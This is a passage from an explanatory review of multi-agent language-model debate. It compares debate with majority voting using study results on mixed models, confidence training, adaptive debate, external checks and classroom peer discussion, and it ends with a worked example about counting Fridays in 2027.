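The three independent voters from the start of this section show how large this effect can be. Each has a 70% chance of being right on every question. All three agree on 37% of questions, and they are right on 93% of those. On the rest, two voters agree, and those two are right 70% of the time. This 23-point gap exists even though the voters never communicate and all questions are equally hard. Differences in difficulty would widen the gap. They were large in this study, where accuracy ranged from 5% on a set of programming problems to 78% on questions that required combining several facts.

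The paper cautions against treating extra rounds as useless, since the longer debates also produced 61% of all the right answers. Many debates also went wrong for more mundane reasons. In 46% of them, at least one model gave no usable answer at some point, often because its response was blank.

In the same study, the initial majority was right 39% of the time across all tasks in this analysis. Debate overturned 9% of the correct majorities and corrected 34% of the wrong ones, so 56% of the final answers were right. That would be a gain of 17 points over majority vote, far more than in any of the equal-computation comparisons.

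On medical questions, only 7% of the initial majorities counted as right, compared with 63% of the final answers. Most of this gain probably did not come from persuasion. New evidence doesn't explain it either, because models that could look things up in textbooks did no better than models that could not. Missing or unreadable first answers seem a more likely cause. On ethical judgments, debate lowered the share of groups that were right from 70.5% to 61.5%. Becker and colleagues also found that debate did worse than a vote on moral questions, although one model in the debate had read misleading information.

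A lone dissenter fared worse in larger groups. With three members, 11% of debates had a correct minority that lost, and 8% had a correct minority and ended with the correct answer. With seven members, the figures were 18% and 2.5%.

Testing whether length itself causes errors requires running the same questions for different numbers of rounds, as *Debate or Vote* did. Between two rounds and five, average accuracy fell from 73.8% to 70.5% for Qwen and from 69.3% to 67.6% for Llama. The extra rounds may therefore have lowered accuracy, but by far less than the 36 points that separate short debates from long ones.

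## Changes to the protocol that make correction more likely

Debate is more accurate than a majority vote only when it corrects more wrong majorities than it overturns right ones. A protocol can improve that balance by making it more likely that at least one member starts with the right answer, or by helping members judge when to change their minds. If nobody starts with the right answer, these changes may not be enough, and the group needs outside evidence.

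### Mixing different models

Different models share fewer mistakes than copies of one model do, so a mixed group should be more likely to start with at least one right answer. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) tested 80 teams of three different open models on arithmetic, word problems, exam questions and common-sense questions. Each team wrote nine responses, three at the start and six over two rounds of discussion. The paper compared this with a vote among nine independent answers from the same three models. Debate scored 88.4% and the vote 89.4%, a small but statistically significant difference that appeared again on a second set of problems.

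Mixed teams did correct each other more often, overturning 63.7% of wrong first-round majorities, while teams of copies of one model overturned 42.9%. Voting could still do better because extra answers also overturn wrong majorities. If two of a team's first three answers are wrong, six more independent answers will often outvote them.

The strength of the members mattered much more than their variety. Teams of three strong models scored 93.7% and teams of three weak ones 75.6%. Mixing models helped some weaker teams on knowledge questions. In 19 combinations of team and task, debate beat the team's best member by at least ten points, and by 13.5 on average. Ferreira and colleagues picked these cases because debate did well in them, but the vote did even better, beating the best member by 16.4 points.

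Mixed groups can also do worse than copies of their best model. On word problems with awkward numbers, Bertalanič and Fortuna found that debate between Qwen and Llama models scored 33.7%, while debate among copies of Qwen scored 58.8%. Mixed groups scored below the best single-model group in six of eight comparisons. In one exception, a group of Llama and Ministral models scored 62.0%, while copies of Llama scored 39.3% and copies of Ministral 20.7%. In *M3MAD-Bench* (2026), most mixed groups scored between the worst and best single-model groups. Anyone who already knows which model is best should therefore compare a mixed group with several answers from that model.

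An easier way to make copies differ is to give each one a character to play. Ferreira and colleagues tried 50 unusual characters, including a Zen master who speaks in riddles. Debate among three nearly identical characters was less accurate than debate without characters, by 4.3 points on word problems and 7.3 on common-sense questions. The most varied trios also lost accuracy, though less, so playing a character seems to have caused the drop. The characters were meant to make the copies' first answers disagree more often, but making the characters more varied had no effect on how often they disagreed.

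Giving members different information might produce more useful disagreement. On the magnetism question about two wires, a student who had considered one force could learn about the other from a partner. Models could learn from each other in the same way if each read a different document before they talked, but there is little evidence that this helps them answer questions jointly. The clearest benefits of unequal information come from debate for oversight, where the debaters have read something the judge has not. Private information can also be false. In Becker and colleagues' debates on moral questions, one misinformed member was enough to make the debate less accurate than a vote.

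### Choosing answers that differ

In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) got more variety from a single model by sampling ten answers to each question and starting the debate with the five that differed most. The chance that at least one of the five was right rose from 79% to 91% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 74% to 90% for Llama-3.1-8B.

Those figures mostly reflect the benefit of drawing ten answers instead of five. If the ten include no more than five distinct answers, the procedure keeps every distinct answer, including the right one if it was drawn. The rise for Qwen is also suspiciously large. The procedure added only 0.16 distinct answers per question, so about three-quarters of the added answers must have been right.

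The selection also discards information. Suppose eight of the ten answers are A, one is B and one is C. The debate then starts with three As, one B and one C, and the models cannot tell how rare B and C were. This gives uncommon mistakes too much weight on easy questions, which may be why the method did worse than a vote on the full set of exam questions, by 2.1 points for Qwen and 2.4 for Llama. Averaged over six sets of questions, it beat the vote by 0.7 points for Qwen and 1.1 for Llama, but it used about 30 responses per question and the vote used five.

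### Keeping the first answers and stopping early

A few safeguards take almost no extra work. The first is to record each model's answer before it reads the others', as Mazur's students do when they vote alone. The record shows which questions the models initially disagreed on, which is soon hard to see once they start discussing.

A system can limit discussion to questions on which its models disagree. This saves the most computation when the models usually agree, but it prevents discussion from correcting an error they all share. That loss is probably small, because groups that agree on a wrong answer seldom correct it through discussion.

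Discussion can also be kept short. When Ferreira and colleagues varied the number of rounds for ten mixed teams, accuracy rose from 84.6% on the first answers to 87.2% after one exchange, then stayed level through the fifth round. On common-sense questions, accuracy fell after the first exchange.

A model can take in only a limited amount of text, called its context window, and a debate's transcript grows every round. When the transcript fills the window, the model has no room to answer, and a blank response counts as wrong. On a set of graduate-level science questions, debate with Qwen3.5-27B scored 24% with a window of about 16,000 tokens and 82% with one of about 131,000. Across Ferreira and colleagues' teams of copies, debate first appeared to trail the vote by 1.84 points, but it trailed by 0.06 after they reran the affected debates with more room. Some earlier reports of debate doing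 badly may contain the same fault.

The initial vote is also a sensible fallback. In He and colleagues' two-to-one disagreements, the lone model was right about a quarter of the time. If the majority was right in the rest, the odds against the lone model were about three to one, so switching to its answer made sense only if a model that was right would be more than three times as likely to make its argument as a model that was wrong. GPT-4o did not meet that standard when it judged those debates, and never overruling the majority would have given 24 more right answers.

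### Confidence that means something

Students in Tullis and Goldstone's classes did better than they would have by always following the more confident partner, but confidence still carried information. Models can exchange it too, if their stated confidence is accurate and they know how to use it. Zhu and colleagues trained models to do both. Each model gave an answer and a score from 0 to 10, and the training rewarded it, apart from a scaling factor, by

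$$r=z\ln w+(1-z)\ln(1-w)$$

where w is the confidence converted to a number between 0 and 1, and z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Honesty earns the highest average reward. A model that is right 70% of the time averages −0.61 if it reports 0.7 and −0.76 if it reports 0.9, because the penalty for being confidently wrong is so large. A second reward, for reaching the right answer in the debate, taught the models to make use of each other's scores.

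In the urn model, a confident answer would now add more balls than a hesitant one. If right answers tend to be more confident, the average belief in the right answer rises each round instead of staying level. The table gives accuracy averaged over Zhu and colleagues' six sets of questions.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vote among five answers | 74.3% | 68.5% |
| Ordinary debate | 70.3% | 66.7% |
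| Debate with varied first answers | 74.9% | 69.5% |
| Debate after confidence training | 75.5% | 70.9% |
| Both changes | 76.0% | 70.8% |
| Varied answers, training without confidence | 74.0% | 70.0% |

Confidence training moved debate from a few points below the vote to one or two points above it. The models in the last two rows all had training and varied first answers, so the difference between those rows suggests that confidence itself contributed one to two points. The gains also appeared on two sets of questions that the training had not covered. However, the vote in the first row came from untrained models, and a vote among the trained models would have been a harder test.

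Without such training, sharing confidence is less reliable. In *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression* (2025), raw confidence scores often failed to show which of two models knew more. Adjusting the scores did not consistently help, perhaps because it sometimes made them too low.

A measured track record is harder for a model to overstate, but it may be more useful for weighting votes than for steering a discussion. When Ferreira and colleagues weighted each model's vote by its accuracy alone, voting outperformed debate by a wider margin. In a debate, the other models are shown the record only as a label, and Batra and colleagues found that labels could strongly sway a model regardless of the quality of the argument.

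### Training models to read their peers

Models can also be trained for discussion. *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) compares models trained with and without their peers' answers in view. Training with the answers in view made the vote after debate more accurate in six of eight cases. For an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, the vote's accuracy rose from 57.2% to 60.8%. Accuracy before any discussion improved in only five of the eight cases, so the models seem to have learned something about using other answers as well as about mathematics.

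Some reported gains from debate training come from comparisons in which the models also changed. In *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026), a mixed team without debate training averaged 52.4% after debate, and the best team containing trained members averaged 56.9%. But the second team also replaced the first team's two copies of Qwen2.5-3B with Qwen3-4B, a different and larger model. A fairer sign of progress is that a trained team drawn from both models gained 5.0 points between its first and last answers, and improved on all four sets of questions.

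### Confidence-guided adaptive debate

Yoa and colleagues combined several of these ideas in a procedure that starts a discussion only when a model seems unsure. One copy of the model, the leader, is responsible for the answer throughout, and the others can only comment on its work.

The procedure measures the leader's doubt from the probabilities it gave to the tokens in its final answer. It looks at the least probable token, and at the largest entropy, a measure of how widely the model spread its probability over alternatives. Discussion starts if

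$$\min_k p_k<\tau_p\quad\text{or}\quad\max_k H_k>\tau_H$$

Here p is the probability of each token the leader wrote, H is the entropy at that point, and each τ is a threshold. With thresholds of 0.8 for p and 0.5 for H, an answer containing a token with a probability of 0.62 would start a discussion. So would an even choice between two tokens, which has an entropy of about 0.69.

1. The leader solves the problem alone. If neither threshold is crossed, its answer is final.
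2. Otherwise, a devil's advocate attacks the weakest point in the solution, and the leader revises it.
3. If the leader is still unsure, a collaborator offers hints, and the leader revises again.
4. If doubt remains, a copy playing a senior expert explains what the leader has missed, and the leader writes its last answer.

The commenting copies are not allowed to give their own answers, so the leader cannot adopt one or side with a majority. This removes the most direct way for the leader to conform, though a persuasive but mistaken criticism can still mislead it.

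The next table compares the procedure with the vote among seven answers on the same mathematics problems as before.

| Model and task | Accuracy | Lead over the vote, points | Tokens | Share of the vote's tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, competition problems | 87.2% | +0.8 | 1,100 | 21% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, hardest competition problems | 57.1% | +0.4 | 1,800 | 24% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, altered word problems | 93.4% | +2.2 | 400 | 15% |
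| GPT-4.1-mini, competition problems | 74.2% | +0.4 | 1,800 | 25% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, hardest competition problems | 86.6% | +1.9 | 2,600 | 22% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, altered word problems | 94.8% | 0.0 | 500 | 21% |

Most of the leads are too small to mean much. On the 500 competition problems, 0.8 points is four problems. The saving in tokens is much clearer, since the procedure matched the vote with at most a quarter as many. Running the procedure five times and taking a vote raised Gemini's accuracy on the competition problems to 88.0%, with about as many tokens as the ordinary vote.

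Yoa and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the gain over the leader working alone:

$$\text{gain}\ge P(U)\,\rho\,\delta$$

P(U) is the chance that the leader is unsure, ρ is the chance that a peer then contributes something pointing to the right answer, and δ is how much such a contribution raises the leader's chance of being right. The proof assumes that discussion does no harm when no peer contributes anything useful, but earlier results give reason to doubt that assumption.

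The gain can be small. GPT-4.1-mini's probability fell below the threshold for discussion on 22.6% of the competition problems, or about 113 of them, and the procedure produced only six more right answers than the single model. Raising the threshold to 0.95 led to discussion on 42.8% of problems and brought accuracy to 75.1%. The experiment did not test a leader that reconsiders alone when it falls below the threshold, so some of the gain may come from reconsidering rather than from the peers.

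The leader's confident mistakes never reach the discussion. Among answers whose least probable token had a probability of at least 0.99, 14.5% were wrong. Yoa and colleagues chose not to send these answers to discussion, partly because copies of the leader tend to miss the same errors. In other cases, the leader accepted a valid criticism but could not work out the correct solution. The token savings shrink with weaker models, which are unsure more often. With Llama-3-8B, the procedure used 70% as many tokens as a vote and scored 32.9%, compared with 31.8% for the vote.

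### Checking against something outside the group

When every model in a group is wrong, the group needs a source of information its members don't already share. For a calculation, that could be a program that computes the answer. For a factual question, it could be a search, and for a mathematical argument, a proof checker, which tests every step against formal rules.

Some checks can only accept or reject a proposed answer. If any member of a group proposes the right answer, a perfect check of this kind will identify it, however many members disagree, so the group will do as well as the oracle. With Zhu and colleagues' ten answers from Qwen, the group would score 91%. If all the proposed answers are wrong, the check will reject them all, which shows the group that it was wrong but doesn't give it the right answer.

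The rejection helps further only if it prompts a new attempt. If each new attempt has a 10% chance of being right, five independent attempts would produce at least one right answer 41% of the time. If the attempts all repeated the same misunderstanding, they would succeed or fail together, and the chance would stay at 10%. An error message that shows where a solution failed may be more useful than a bare rejection, because it can make the next attempt different.

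When right answers are rare, the check also has to be very accurate. Suppose it accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones. If 10 out of 100 answers are right, it would accept those 10 and about 4.5 of the 90 wrong ones, so nearly a third of the accepted answers would be wrong.

Other checks supply an answer. A program that calculates a total can give a group the right answer when no member had it, but only if the program represents the question correctly. Models that all misread a drawing, as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro did with the boat and the drone, could write the same misreading into their code. Searching has a similar weakness, since every member may find the same false page.

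Checking quotations automatically can stop some bad arguments. In the collaborative debate that Chen and colleagues recommend, debaters quote their evidence, and an exact-match test checks that each quotation appears in the source. The test catches invented quotations, which are a problem when debaters compete to win, but it doesn't show whether a genuine quotation supports the claim.

Where no mechanical test exists, a competent judge can take its place. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debaters defended assigned statements for three rounds and were not allowed to concede. The debates led people to correct their judgments but did not have this effect on weaker AI models. Having several weak judges confer does not solve the problem, since debate lowered accuracy in every configuration Laddha and colleagues tested, including mixes of different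 models. Their best small judge was right only 89.6% of the time, even though it could see the reference answer.

### What teachers do

A physics class has an instructor who can judge which answers are right. *Combining Peer Discussion with Instructor Explanation Increases Student Learning* (Smith et al., 2011) tested how much the instructor adds to discussion in two genetics courses, one with 150 students taking it for their major and one with 62 other students. Students answered a question alone and later answered a second question on the same concept. In between, they either heard the instructor explain the first question or discussed it and then heard the explanation. For some questions in the majors' course, students only discussed the question and were then told the right answer without the reasons for it. The researchers assigned questions to these conditions at random.

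Smith and colleagues measured the improvement from the first question to the second as a share of the possible improvement. Discussion alone and explanation alone produced about equal gains. In both courses, discussion followed by explanation produced roughly twice the gain of explanation alone. The researchers suggest that struggling with a question prepares students to learn from the explanation, and 64% of the majors and 84% of the other students agreed.

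The combination also took longer. In the majors' course, it averaged 4 minutes 42 seconds per question, compared with 1 minute 54 seconds for explanation alone, so the gain per minute was no greater. In the non-majors' course, it took about 50% longer than explanation alone and doubled the gain. Smith and colleagues argue that more minutes of talk or explanation would have added little, but they did not test this. The benefit also varied among students. The weakest students in the non-majors' course gained only slightly more from the combination than from explanation, while the strongest students in both courses gained least from explanation alone.

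Mazur advises holding a discussion only when the first vote shows that it could help. Crouch and Mazur recommend questions that between 35% and 70% of students answer correctly alone. If fewer do, the question may be ambiguous, or too few students may understand the idea to explain it to the others. Discussion has little room to improve the result if more than 70% are already correct. eSchool News' *Ending the ‘tyranny of the lecture’* (2011) reports a later version with limits of 30% and 70%. A University of New Brunswick teaching guide uses the same limits and warns that discussion becomes "a sharing of ignorance" when too few students have the right answer.

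The exact limits probably matter little. If a share p of students is right, pairs form at random, split pairs end right with probability s and nobody else changes, accuracy rises by

$$p(1-p)(2s-1)$$

If split pairs succeed 78% of the time, as Singh's did, the gain is 14 points when half the class is right, 13 when 35% are, and 12 when 30% or 70% are. It drops to 5 points when only 10% are right. The gain on a very hard question is probably smaller than this formula implies, because more of the right answers will be guesses that nobody can defend.

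*Ten quick tips for creating an effective lesson* gives teachers a similar rule that depends on which answers students chose. If everyone is right, the teacher moves on. If everyone has made the same mistake, the teacher addresses that misconception. If the answers are mixed, the students discuss them. Teachers can follow this rule because they know the answer. Someone using three models can't tell from their agreement whether they are all right or all wrong.

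### Three models and one question

Suppose a user asks three different models how many Fridays there are in 2027. The answer is 53, because the year begins on a Friday and has one day more than 52 weeks, but a model could easily answer 52 by counting only the full weeks. The models answer separately, and the user records each answer.

If all three models answer 52, a vote returns 52 and a discussion has no disagreement to resolve. Whether to check the answer depends on how much time a mistake would waste. Suppose unanimous answers to questions like this are wrong 10% of the time, and a check takes five minutes of work. Checking is worthwhile if a mistake would waste an hour and a half, because it saves nine minutes on average. If a mistake would waste only twenty minutes, checking saves two on average, so the user should accept the answer. Here, a program that lists the dates and counts the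 Fridays would correct all three models.

If two models say 52 and one says 53, the choice depends on how easily the lone model could prove its case. The table illustrates this with hypothetical rates. It assumes that in splits like this, the majority is right 70% of the time, the lone model 20%, and neither 10%. It also assumes that when an argument is easy to check, a lone model that is right persuades the others 50% of the time, and a majority that is right gives way 5% of the time. For a bare fact, those rates are 30% and 20%.

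| Kind of question | Vote | One round of discussion | Perfect check of each answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easily checked argument | 70% | 76.5% | 90% |
| Bare fact | 70% | 62% | 90% |

Discussion beats the vote here only if the rate at which a lone correct model persuades the others is more than 3.5 times the rate at which a correct majority gives way. The Friday question probably meets this condition, because the lone model only has to point out the extra day and name the weekday on which the year begins. One exchange should be enough, and if the models still disagree, the user can run the program. The user should instead look up a date in an obscure person's life, or keep the original vote if there is nowhere to look.

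If the three models' counts are 51, 52 and 53, there is no majority, and at least two of them are wrong. Using the program is then the best first step, because its result does not depend on any of the models having counted correctly.
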